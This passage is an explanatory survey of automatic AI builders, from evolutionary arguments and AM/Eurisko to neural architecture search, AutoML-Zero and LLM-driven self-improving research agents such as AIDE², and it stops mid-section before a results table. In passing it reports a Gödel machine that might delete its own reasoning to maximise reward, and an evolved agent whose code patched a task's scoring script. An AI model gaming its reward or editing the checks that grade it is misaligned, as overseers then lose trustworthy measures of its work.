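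A more practical remedy is to reuse earlier results. Chedid cites a 1985 proposal by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of learning, in which a machine stores the solutions it finds so that later programs can refer to them instead of containing them. Suppose a 100-bit program consists of five 20-bit parts, each of which solves a smaller problem with its own test. At one second per run, finding the parts separately takes about two months. If a reference to a stored part takes four bits, the whole program shrinks to 20 bits, and finding it takes another twelve days. As with the box with several lamps, the saving depends on having a test for every part, so somebody still has to find a good series of smaller problems.

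### Evolution as an existence proof

Natural selection combines variation and selection in the same way, and it has produced human beings. Genes vary through mutation and recombination, and organisms that leave more offspring pass on more copies of their genes. No intelligence proposes the changes or judges them. Survival and reproduction determine which changes spread, and no one designed that test.

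Several philosophers and engineers have used this as an argument that people can make AI. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets it out as follows, where "AI" means artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

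He uses "before long" to mean within centuries, and "defeaters" to mean things that stop people from using an ability they have, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. He supports premise 2 by noting that evolution needs no prior intelligence or foresight to produce intelligence, so people, who have both, should in principle be able to produce it much faster.

Chalmers also lists ways to resist the argument. One could deny that evolution produced intelligence, or say that it needed supernatural help, a history too complex to duplicate, or enormous luck. To clarify the disagreement, he suggests adding that evolution did it "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who believes in divine intervention or extraordinary luck will then reject premise 1, and premise 2 becomes more plausible. He thinks premise 1 is plausible even with the addition.

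The argument combines two claims. The first is that a process without intelligence can produce intelligence. If evolution produced people the way biologists think it did, that single case proves the claim, however lucky it was. The second is that people can get a similar result in a reasonable time. Whether they can depends on how hard it was for intelligence to evolve and how much of that process they would have to repeat.

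Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments for the second claim. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that fast computers will be able to rerun something like natural selection. The argument from problem difficulty is that a problem blind evolution could solve can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it too, perhaps by a different method. Both arguments depend on the assumption that human intelligence was not exceptionally hard to evolve.

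### The cost of repeating evolution

To estimate how much computation it would take to rerun evolution, Shulman and Bostrom count only nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. An engineer wouldn't need to evolve the chemistry that cells use for energy, because computers run on electricity. There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world. A fruit fly has about 10⁵ neurons, so if every insect had as many, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. Other animals might raise the total to 10²⁵. Humans add very little, since before farming there were fewer than ten million of them, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

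Computing power is usually measured in FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations per second. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOPS, a realistic electrical model about 1,200,000, and the most detailed models up to 10,000 times more. Models that treat groups of neurons together might need up to 1,000 times less than the simple one. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. (The inputs they list seem to give about 10³⁴ at the low end, which would only make the task harder.) The most powerful supercomputer when they wrote ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, so even by their lowest estimate the simulation would have taken 10¹⁵ years. They calculated that another century of the usual growth in computing power would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputers have since passed 10¹⁸ FLOPS.

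An engineer could avoid much of natural selection's waste. Natural selection doesn't favour intelligence as such, and a larger brain's benefits can be outweighed by the extra food it needs and the slower growth it causes. Much selection goes into contests between parasites and immune systems, and the same lethal mutations keep occurring. Engineers could test directly for reasoning, raise the difficulty gradually, or evolve only a learning algorithm and leave the rest to training. Shulman and Bostrom say that such changes could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that they know of no good way to estimate the reduction. Their figures also leave out some of the computation, such as simulating bodies and surroundings. Using robots in the real world would avoid that simulation, but their generations couldn't run faster than real time, so important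 steps might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the reduction is large enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed.

Evolution could make progress only because many partial improvements helped creatures survive. Too few creatures have lived for it to have tried every possible genome. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. If each had tested a different setting of a box of on-off switches, 10⁴⁰ creatures could have tried every setting of about 133 switches. A human genome has about three billion letters. Ashby had made a similar point when he wrote that evolution would have been far slower if small changes did not usually have small effects.

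### The selection effect

Shulman and Bostrom show that we can't tell how hard it was for intelligence to evolve just from the fact that it evolved on Earth. Suppose that in one possible world human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life, and that in another it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both worlds, every civilisation that looks into its own past will find that evolution produced intelligence there, because planets where evolution failed have nobody on them to notice. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions for making an observation partly determine what people observe.

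The weight this objection deserves depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Should you think the coin landed heads?

According to the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers of some relevant kind. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, only 1 per cent are. Someone in one of those rooms should therefore consider heads a hundred times more likely than tails, with a probability of 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails a hundred times more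 likely before they see their room number, which exactly cancels the evidence from the number, so heads and tails are equally likely.

The two assumptions give very different results when applied to evolution. With self-sampling alone, the fact that we evolved is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because all observers would find that they had evolved, however hard it was. With self-indication, the world where intelligence is common becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely than the world where it is rare, since it has that many more planets with observers like us. Even evidence that favoured the second world by a trillion trillion to one would make almost no difference. Some people will see this as a reason to reject self-indication. Self-indication also makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, if one starts with any probability above zero that they do.

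### Octopuses, crows and locks

People who use self-sampling alone can still learn from animals outside our line of descent. Our ancestors had to evolve nervous systems for us to exist, but octopuses did not have to become intelligent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have memory, communicate visually and use tools. Crows and elephants also became intelligent separately from us. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Such cases of convergent evolution, in which separate lines develop the same ability, suggest that a fairly clever animal can evolve from one with a simple nervous system without extraordinary luck.

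Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge limits to this evidence. An octopus brain may work in a way that evolution can't easily extend to human-level thought, much as a chess program's methods don't extend to other tasks. These animals also share a planet and a common ancestor. Eyes evolved many times, but they all use related proteins that were already present in the common ancestor of animals with eyes. Intelligence may likewise have depended on some obscure and extremely unlikely feature of the wormlike ancestor. No other species has reached the human level, which might mean that the last step is hard, or only that the first species to take it drives out its rivals, as humans may have done. In related slides, Shulman lists the remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the step from crows and chimpanzees to humans is hard, or the common ancestor had an unusually extensible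 brain, a coincidence we would observe because observers arise only on planets where it happened.

The timing of evolution provides some further evidence. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. Some of the locks would normally take far more than an hour. In the successful attempts, each of these hard locks takes about the same time, however hard it is, and about as much time is left over at the end. So a long remainder means there were few hard locks. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion. If human intelligence required seven hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than the Earth's whole habitable life, only 21 per cent of successful planets would have finished as early as ours. With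 a hundred hard steps, the figure in the same model is below one in a billion.

Timing also gives some support to the view that selection rarely produces intelligence. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that we have no reason to expect the typical time for intelligence to evolve to match the lifetime of a star, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, most civilisations would appear early in the life of their planets, and ours did not. It is therefore probably much longer, which would mean that very few planets like ours ever produce intelligence.

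Shulman and Bostrom conclude that self-indication strongly supports the view that evolving intelligence was not extremely hard, and that self-sampling gives it perhaps moderate support. The timing model also implies that there was probably at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Much of the remaining doubt is therefore about far earlier events, such as the origin of neurons. But even if neurons took extraordinary luck to evolve, engineers would not need that luck, because they can study existing neurons. Their models may still leave out a detail that matters for intelligence, even if they predict a neuron's behaviour well.

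## Automatic builders written by hand

Natural selection had a planet full of animals and hundreds of millions of years to work with. A program that searches for AI designs has far less, so people have to choose its search space, write its evaluator, provide its data and usually give it something to start from. This help reduces how much the program has to find itself. Researchers wrote the best-known programs of this kind between 1976 and 2020. Newer systems have long since surpassed their scores, but these older programs are the best evidence of how far an automatic builder can get without earlier AI, because none of them contains a previously trained general model.

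### AM and Eurisko

*Discovery in Mathematics as Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1976) describes AM, a program that imitated one part of elementary mathematical research, the development of new concepts. Its heuristics, or rules of thumb, put tasks on a shared agenda. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown) explains that some rules led AM to promising topics, experiments, hypotheses and definitions, while others rated the results for usefulness and "interestingness". AM added its discoveries to its stock of concepts and could then build on them.

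One useful rule of this sort is to look at extreme cases. Applied to divisors, it leads to numbers with very few of them, such as the primes, which have exactly two. AM started with simple ideas about sets and reached primes and Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians had known these for centuries, but two of the ideas AM produced were new to both its author and its user. That is a sensible standard of novelty, because an author who already knows a result may unintentionally write rules that lead to it. People had supplied AM's starting concepts and its rules for proposing and judging new ones.

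AM eventually ran out of interesting results. According to Lenat and Brown, it had opened up new fields but apparently couldn't discover powerful heuristics suited to them. The obvious remedy was to let a program study heuristics as one more field. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1980) asks whether finding new heuristics requires separate "meta-heuristics". If it did, something would have to improve the meta-heuristics too, which would start a regress like the one about builders.

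AM's successor, Eurisko, applied its heuristics to heuristics. Suppose one heuristic, Explore, looks at special cases of any concept that has many examples, and another, Narrow, writes a more selective version of any heuristic that often applies but rarely produces anything useful. Narrow can then revise Explore, and because Narrow is a heuristic too, it can also revise itself, so no further layer is needed. Lenat (1983) lists eight subjects on which Eurisko worked, including number theory, three-dimensional computer chips, naval fleets and the discovery of heuristics that help to discover heuristics. Its best-known success was with fleets, which won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982.

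Eurisko also stalled, and Lenat and Brown came to a different explanation, which concerned how AM represented its concepts. AM stored each one as a short function in Lisp, a programming language whose basic operations are close to elementary mathematics. A small change to such a function often gives another meaningful concept. For example, one function tests whether two lists are equal by comparing them item by item. If the comparison is deleted, the function tests only whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number. In subjects further from Lisp, people first had to design a notation in which small changes made sense. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) describes the general constraint as a close coupling between the form of an expression and its meaning.

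Ashby had expected search to work where small changes have small effects. Lisp helped create that condition for AM, so some of the program's apparent ability came from its author's choice of language.

### The bootstrap fallacy

Many researchers concluded from such cases that no machine can improve itself without limit, and called the belief that one can the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall examines three arguments for their view.

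One argument is from experience. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, listed self-improvement among seven topics to study. Over the next half-century, programs that learned from experience did so only within areas that people had defined, and more general programs gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them in. Genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection, hit a similar limit to AM and Eurisko. Hall finds it ironic that critics cite AM and Eurisko most often, since they came closest to the kind of learning everyone wanted.

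The argument from animals is that every known intelligence has a ceiling. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build a chimpanzee-level AI. People learn quickly in childhood and then settle into a fairly fixed understanding. Nobody has observed a mind whose improvements speed up further improvements without end, so anyone who thinks such a mind is possible has to show how it would work.

The third argument concerns inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some explanations over others. A learner that assumes all relationships are straight lines needs only two points to find one, but can never learn a curve. A learner that considers every possible relationship needs an enormous amount of data. More general learners therefore learn more slowly, which suggests that every usable learner has limits.

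Hall's main reply is that science as a whole has no obvious limit, despite the limits of individual scientists. Scientists forget things, get set in their ways and die, but the community keeps their results and replaces theories that stop working. Different people also have different biases, so a community can try many of them and eventually find one that suits the problem. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build enough to form a scientific community. Hall concludes that unlimited improvement is possible but requires a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so any runaway growth would be slower than some writers feared.

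He also argues from evolution, which builds structures by search, as AM did. Each new structure enlarges the space evolution has to search next, so it should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, some technique must keep the search manageable as complexity grows, and programmers might be able to copy it.

The argument from experience is the weakest of the three, because fifty years of failures by small programs on slow computers are weak evidence about all possible programs. In 2007 Hall thought automatic programming was so poorly developed that he expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. But programming became one of the first skilled jobs that language models did well. The reply from science is stronger, but it doesn't help anyone starting without AI, because it assumes a machine that already equals a human. Evolution is the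 more relevant example for a builder that starts with no intelligence, and Hall doesn't know what its technique is.

### A machine that waits for proof

Eurisko kept whatever changes its rules rated highly, and the rating could be wrong. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that changes itself only after proving that the change helps. People supply an ordinary problem solver, which can be a poor one, and a program that searches for proofs. They also supply a utility function, which defines success exactly, and axioms that describe the computer, the program's own code and whatever they know about its surroundings. Utility is typically the total reward that the machine can expect from the present time *t* to the end of its life, *T*:

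u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each moment and E stands for the expected value. While the problem solver gets on with its work, the proof searcher looks for a new piece of code together with a proof that

u(run the new code now) > u(carry on as before)

When the machine finds such a pair, it runs the new code, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. The proof searcher initially uses a version of Levin search to test short programs that write proofs. Levin search cannot change its own method, but a Gödel machine can replace it with a faster one if it can prove that the switch is worthwhile.

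In this inequality, "carry on as before" includes continuing to look for other rewrites, so the proof has to show that making this change now beats waiting for a better one. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available, provided that its axioms are consistent. The proof doesn't have to calculate either utility. For example, it may be easy to show that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment needed to install the faster version.

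The guarantee covers the machine's utility, not its intelligence. If the machine gets the most reward by pressing a lever forever, it may delete its proof searcher to press faster. It may even change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better by the old one's standard.

Gödel's theorem implies that some true statements have no proof, so the Gödel machine has to pass up any improvement whose value it can't prove, as well as those whose proofs are too long to find in its lifetime. Schmidhuber answers that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". But people improve AI systems all the time without proofs, by trying a change and keeping it if the results get better. The Gödel machine can partly accommodate this, because its axioms may include probabilities and it could prove that an experiment is worth doing on average.

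The hard part is then writing the axioms, which would have to describe photographs precisely enough to prove, for example, that a network with an extra layer will probably recognise more of them. Nobody can do this for the changes that matter in practice, so the proof requirement has kept the Gödel machine a theoretical design. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research agent from 2025, also rewrites its own code but relies on tests instead of proofs.

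### Searching for network designs

Testing is also the basis of neural architecture search, which looks for good network designs, or architectures. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used a small network, the controller, to propose the designs of larger ones. The controller's weights start out random, so it contains no earlier AI. Each round has four steps:

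1. The controller writes a design as a list of choices. For each layer it picks the height and width of the filters (small pattern detectors that slide over the image), the number of filters, and which earlier layers feed into this one.
2. An ordinary program builds the candidate network and trains it in the usual way.
3. The program measures the candidate's accuracy on images that it didn't train on. This accuracy, cubed, is the reward.
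4. The program adjusts the controller's weights to make designs with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

For a batch of *m* designs, the program moves the controller's weights in the direction

(1/m) Σₖ (Rₖ − b) ∇ log P(design k)

where Rₖ is the reward of design *k*, *b* is a running average of earlier scores, and P is the probability with which the controller chose the design. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises the quantity after it fastest. Suppose *b* is 0.65. A candidate with 90 per cent accuracy has a reward of 0.729, so its design becomes more likely, with a strength of 0.079. One with 80 per cent accuracy has a reward of 0.512, so its design becomes less likely, with a strength of 0.138. The controller never receives an explanation of why a design did well.

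Zoph and Le tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each candidate design trained on 45,000 images, seeing each one 50 times, and was scored on another 5,000. The search tried 12,800 designs, training 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) gives the time as three to four weeks, equivalent to running one GPU for about 46 to 61 years.

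The best resulting network misclassified 3.65 per cent of the test images, against 3.74 per cent for a comparable network designed by people. Another human design, which used a technique that Zoph and Le had left out, reached 3.46 per cent. People also helped design the controller's best network. They chose where to put two layers that shrink the image, and the controller then found a design with an error of 4.47 per cent. They reduced the error to 3.65 per cent by adding 40 filters to every layer. Without the layers that shrink the image, the controller's best network had an error of 5.50 per cent.

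Zoph and Le also searched for a better unit for language models. The search space contained about 6 × 10¹⁶ designs, and the controller could try 15,000 of them. Researchers score such models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The best model had a perplexity of 62.4 on a standard collection of news text, 3.6 below the previous record. The unit also slightly improved a translation system without any retuning, which suggests that its advantage was not specific to one test.

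### How well does random choice do?

Zoph and Le reported that their controller clearly beat random search. Later methods needed much less computation, but few researchers compared them properly with random choice. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) points out how few random designs two leading methods, ENAS and DARTS, were compared with. ENAS was compared with one on each task, and DARTS with 8 on text and 24 on images.

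Li and Talwalkar gave random search a fairer chance. In one version, a program picks designs at random, trains all of them briefly, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long, and repeats. It got through more than 300 designs in two GPU-days, about the same computing time as DARTS. In another version, all the candidates share one set of weights, so the program can score a design without training it separately. The table shows their results for the language task:

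| Method | How it chooses designs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS | trained controller | 56.3 as published, 58.6 when others retrained its design |
| DARTS | gradual adjustment of a mixture of designs | 55.7 as published, 55.9 when repeated |
| Random search, stopping early | chance | 56.4 |
| Random search, shared weights | chance | 55.5, then 56.5 when repeated |
| Best design by people in the comparison | human judgement | 54.4 |

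The human design had an improved output layer that the others could also have used. On CIFAR-10, random search with shared weights had an average error of 2.85 per cent, and DARTS had 2.76. The gap between two runs of random search on text was as large as most of the gaps between methods, so a single run is weak evidence of which method is better. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers on new search methods from three leading conferences and found that none came with enough material to reproduce its results exactly.

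If random choice does nearly as well as a clever search, good designs must be common in the search space. People had made them common by giving the program types of layer that experts had spent years developing. The program chose how to connect these layers inside a small block, then repeated the block to form the whole network. Li and Talwalkar used the search spaces of DARTS, not the one from 2016, so their result doesn't refute Zoph and Le's comparison. But it does show that a good score is little evidence of how well the search method works unless one knows how well random designs from the same space would do.

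### Starting from empty programs

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, tried to remove most of this help. They searched for whole learning algorithms, made of basic mathematical operations, in a space where good programs are very rare. Each candidate is a program with three parts:

- *Setup* runs once and can prepare the memory.
- *Predict* receives an example, such as an image, and writes down a number as its answer.
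- *Learn* receives the correct answer and can change the memory.

The evaluator runs Setup, then alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples. It then runs only Predict on new examples and measures the accuracy. The memory holds single numbers, lists of numbers (vectors) and tables of numbers (matrices). The 65 operations include adding two numbers, taking a sine and multiplying a matrix by a vector. Real and colleagues chose operations that students typically learn by the end of high school, and left out derivatives and all concepts from machine learning.

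In the main experiments, every program starts empty. The search picks ten programs at random from a population of between 100 and 1,000, copies the best one, usually mutates the copy, and removes the oldest program from the population. A mutation inserts or deletes an instruction, replaces all the instructions in one of the three parts with random ones, or changes a detail such as a constant or a memory address. To save time, the evaluator uses shrunken images, detects programs that behave exactly like earlier ones, and stops testing poor ones early. One processor core can then test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second.

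At those speeds, 10,000 processes running for five days would test between 9 and 43 trillion programs. A blind search testing that many programs could try every string of only about 43 to 45 bits, which is less than six characters of code. As with the box of switches, the search therefore needs a score that rewards partly right answers.

Real and colleagues first measured how rare good programs are. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in 10⁷ matched a standard method, and for slightly harder tasks the figure could be one in 10¹². Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the easy task, and its advantage grew as tasks got harder. Random search found nothing when the relationship was not linear.

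### The rediscovery of backpropagation

For the non-linear tasks, Real and colleagues labeled the examples with "teachers", which are small networks with random weights, and the evolved program had to predict the labels. When there was only one teacher, evolution produced a program that contained that teacher's weights as constants. With 100 teachers, no single set of constants worked for every task, and evolution produced a program that learns the weights for each task.

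This program is a two-layer network trained by backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight contributed to an error. Write *x* for the example, *W* for the first layer's weights and *a* for the second layer's. The program computes

h = max(0, Wx), prediction = a · h

and then the error *e*, the correct label minus the prediction. Let *g* be a vector with a 1 for each unit of the first layer whose value Wx was positive and a 0 for the others, and let η be a constant that sets the size of the steps. The program then makes the changes

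W ← W + η e (a × g) xᵀ, a ← a + η e g

where a × g multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The change to *W* is exactly what calculus prescribes. The change to *a* is only approximate, since the exact formula has *h* in place of *g*.

This is a remarkable result, but people had built much of the answer into the experiment. Real and colleagues say in their introduction that the search starts from empty programs, but in this experiment each part of the program started with random instructions, as many as in a known solution. The search could use only operations that such a network needs, and the data came from the same kind of network that it was meant to rediscover. Evolution still had to find the right order of the instructions and the right memory addresses, which is far beyond random search.

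### What evolution found with less help

The main experiments removed those restrictions. The programs started empty and could grow, nearly all the operations were available, and the tasks used real images. Each task was to tell apart two classes of images from CIFAR-10, such as cats and trucks. The search used 36 of the 45 possible pairs, and the other 9 were used to compare the resulting programs. Half the processes worked on handwritten digits instead, for variety.

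In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program did better on the unseen pairs than a two-layer network designed by people. Real and colleagues then tested the best program on full-size images and on three further collections. They let the two human designs use as much computing time for tuning as the evolved program had used for its discovery and tuning together. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when choosing between two classes:

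| Images | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Linear method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.06 | 82.22 | 77.65 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 88.12 | 85.14 | 59.58 |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 80.78 | 78.44 | 76.44 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 98.60 | 98.21 | 97.90 |

The program added random noise to two copies of the input image and multiplied them together through a matrix of weights. It scaled every correction to the same length. To process new examples, it used the sum of all the weights it had held during training. Researchers already knew versions of all these techniques, but nobody had put them on the list of operations.

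Other runs started from the rediscovered network under different conditions. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs produced a network that adds noise inside itself, which helps prevent it from memorising the examples, compared with none of 30 runs with 800 examples. When the programs had little time to train, all 30 runs produced programs that made the corrections smaller as training went on, compared with 3 of 30 when they had more time. So the conditions of the task, and not just luck, shaped the programs.

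People still supplied a good deal. The division into Setup, Predict and Learn already contains the idea of learning from labelled examples, and the evaluator provides the loop that goes through them. The operations are also less neutral than the high-school rule suggests. They include the outer product, which turns two vectors into a matrix. Few schools teach it, but backpropagation requires it. The list has no derivatives, but it does have a step function that gives 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, which is the derivative of max(0, *x*). After the search, people had to work out what the constants in the evolved code did before they could adjust them for new tasks.

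Real and colleagues acknowledge some of these biases. Their programs handle one example at a time and have no loops, so each layer of a deep network has to evolve separately. The search space couldn't represent convolution, the sliding of filters over an image, which nearly all good image networks of the time used. The evolved program misclassified 16 per cent of images with only two classes, while the networks that Li and Talwalkar compared misclassified about 3 per cent with ten.

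AutoML-Zero nevertheless answers the question that the regress argument left open, because it is an automatic builder that contains no trained model, and it produced, without a person involved at every step, programs that learn. It is unclear whether such a builder could ever produce anything like a modern language model. The evolved programs are about as good as simple networks that people had designed decades earlier, and the search took thousands of processors. Extending it to deep networks would require a richer search space, in which good programs might be even rarer.

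### AI-generating algorithms

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposes to take the approach all the way to general AI, meaning AI roughly as smart as people or smarter. He contrasts it with the "manual" approach, in which researchers design the components of intelligence and fit them together. An AI-generating algorithm would learn by itself how to produce general AI, and Clune says that it needs three "pillars":

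- It searches for network architectures, as Zoph and Le's controller did.
- It searches for the learning algorithms too, as AutoML-Zero did.
- It generates the environments in which its candidates learn.

People did the last of these jobs in nearly every system described above. They chose the photographs, the news text and the teacher networks, and the search stopped being useful once its programs did well on them. A system that makes its own tasks could keep raising the difficulty as its programs improve. But someone still has to define which tasks are worth learning, because a program can generate endless puzzles that teach nothing useful elsewhere.

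Clune's model is evolution. He argues that either approach might reach general AI first and that researchers should pursue both. He also thinks that AI-generating algorithms raise their own safety and ethical questions. Evolution suggests that such an algorithm can exist, but by Shulman and Bostrom's estimates it would need shortcuts that cut the computation by many orders of magnitude.

Language models have since made it much easier to propose useful changes. AutoML-Zero changes programs at random, and most random changes break a program or have no effect. Zoph and Le's controller learned to make better proposals, but only for one kind of design, and it started from scratch each time. A language model has trained on a large amount of human writing and code, so it can read a program and the results of earlier tests and suggest changes that a programmer might try. Far more of its proposals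 are worth testing, and it can work on almost any code without a special list of operations. The test that decides which changes to keep can stay the same, but a builder that uses a language model depends on an earlier AI.

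## Research agents that run on trained language models

Builders that use a language model to propose changes mostly share the same loop:

1. Ordinary code picks a stored program and puts it in a prompt, usually with its score and any error messages.
2. A language model writes a changed version.
3. An evaluator runs the new version and scores it.
4. The code stores the new version with its score, and the next round starts from one of the better versions.

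In most of these systems the model's weights stay fixed, so the proposals improve only because later prompts contain better programs and more results.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that such systems differ mainly in how they organise the search. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026) has the simplest arrangement. It repeatedly edits a single piece of work and keeps each edit that improves the score. AIDE, from Weco AI, stores its programs in a tree, where each program branches off the one it modifies, so the search can go back to an earlier version. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps a population of programs, as AutoML-Zero did. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) names AlphaEvolve among the systems whose algorithms have gone back into the infrastructure for developing AI.

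In all three systems, people designed most of the search procedure. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) applies the loop to the agent's own code. It keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite themselves, and judges them on software engineering tasks. The reasoning is that rewriting an agent is also programming, so a better programmer should be better at it. This is plausible, but the measure is indirect, since an agent could get better at fixing bugs without getting better at designing agents.

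Better proposals don't remove the need for a good evaluator. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement, most of them from 2026, and consistently found that models trained on their own output improve where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, and get worse where it can't. The survey also cites an influential result that language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse.

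### A research agent that rewrites research agents

Weco AI's AIDE² puts one such loop inside another. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task, such as training a model to do well on some measure. It starts from existing code, proposes edits and sees a public score for each. Once it has spent a fixed sum of money on the language model and on running its programs, it chooses one program to submit. The system then scores that program on private data the agent has never seen.

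The outer loop improves the research agent. Another agent reads the code and grades of the earlier research agents and rewrites the best of them, and the new version goes through the same tasks. An agent *a* gets the grade

g(a) = (1/T) Σₜ r(x̂ₜ)

where T is the number of tasks, x̂ₜ is the program that *a* hands in for task *t*, and r is that program's private score. In practice the system runs each task several times and averages the results. After *k* rewrites, the current best agent is

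a* = argmax g(a), over a₀, a₁, …, aₖ

that is, whichever of the agents so far has the highest grade. Suppose there are three tasks and the current best agent scores 0.60, 0.80 and 0.70, for a grade of 0.70. A rewrite that scores 0.65, 0.75 and 0.76 has a grade of 0.72 and replaces it, even though it does worse on one of the tasks.

The fixed budget keeps an agent from raising its grade just by spending more. The private data make it harder to succeed by tuning programs to the public score. This mattered because about a quarter of the working rewrites the system rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public scores.

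The tasks covered machine learning, contest-style programming puzzles, and the design of harnesses for other agents. The starting agent, AIDE₀, was a simplified version of AIDE. It could draft a new program, debug a broken one or improve a working one, and it always built on the program with the highest score.

Weco's engineers chose Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to drive the outer loop and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to run every research agent in the inner loop. Gemini is the cheaper model, but it did as well as more expensive ones at the budgets in the experiment. The engineers kept both trained models fixed, including their weights, so everything AIDE² improved was in the harness.

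Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. The term often means something stronger, a loop in which the improved AI also carries out the next round. In the main run, Weco's commercial research agent, which people had developed over two years, did the rewriting and stayed the same throughout. The research agents it produced never took over the rewriting.

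### What the eight-day run found

The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 rewrites, some of which had bugs and got no grade. The system accepted seven of the 99, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two other complete runs also made progress but accepted only two and four rewrites, so the main run may have been lucky.

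Each grade also depends partly on luck, because the same agent does better on some attempts than on others. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of about 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with this variation. A rewrite can therefore win by chance, and the search will then build on it. The highest of many noisy grades is also likely to be a lucky one, so 0.778 is probably a little too high.

The final agent, AIDE₈₅, searches differently from AIDE₀. It labels each program with one of five strategies, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite", and divides its effort among them with a bandit algorithm, a standard method for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. The algorithm favours strategies that have done well and those it has rarely tried. Every five steps, AIDE₈₅ also takes the best program so far and continues it under a different strategy, in case the current one has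 stopped producing gains.

AIDE₈₅ also writes much shorter prompts than AIDE₀. AIDE₀ put the whole history of earlier programs into its prompts, which sometimes grew too long for the model to accept, and the run ended. AIDE₈₅ includes a short summary instead, and adds recent error messages only if at least 15 per cent of its programs have bugs. In later tests, its prompts ended up 7 to 50 times shorter, which leaves more of a fixed budget for further attempts.

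Other changes had no effect. For example, AIDE₈₅ has a rule meant to stop it from choosing a program with a lucky score, but the rule never changes the programs' order, so it doesn't affect the choice. AIDE₈₅ also includes a small patch to the evaluator for one task, where the scoring script failed completely if a single test case failed. The patch was useful, but it shows that the agent's code could reach part of the system that graded it.

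Many of the proposals were familiar techniques. The bandit rule in AIDE₈₅ comes from a 2002 paper. The rejected rewrites resembled other textbook methods, including separate populations that exchange members, tournaments between candidates, and majority votes. Claude had presumably read about all of these in training. AutoML-Zero, in contrast, had to build its own versions of known techniques from basic arithmetic.

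### Tests outside the run

Srikanth and colleagues then tried the agents on held-out tests, which had played no part in the selection. Three of these resemble the tasks from the run. ALE-Bench uses optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench uses competitions in machine learning, and FML-Bench uses realistic research code. WeatherBench 2 comes from an area that the run did not include. In this test, the agents change the core of a physics-based weather model, and their score is the improvement in its forecasts. AIDE₄₇ is the agent that the system accepted at step 47, and higher scores are better throughout:

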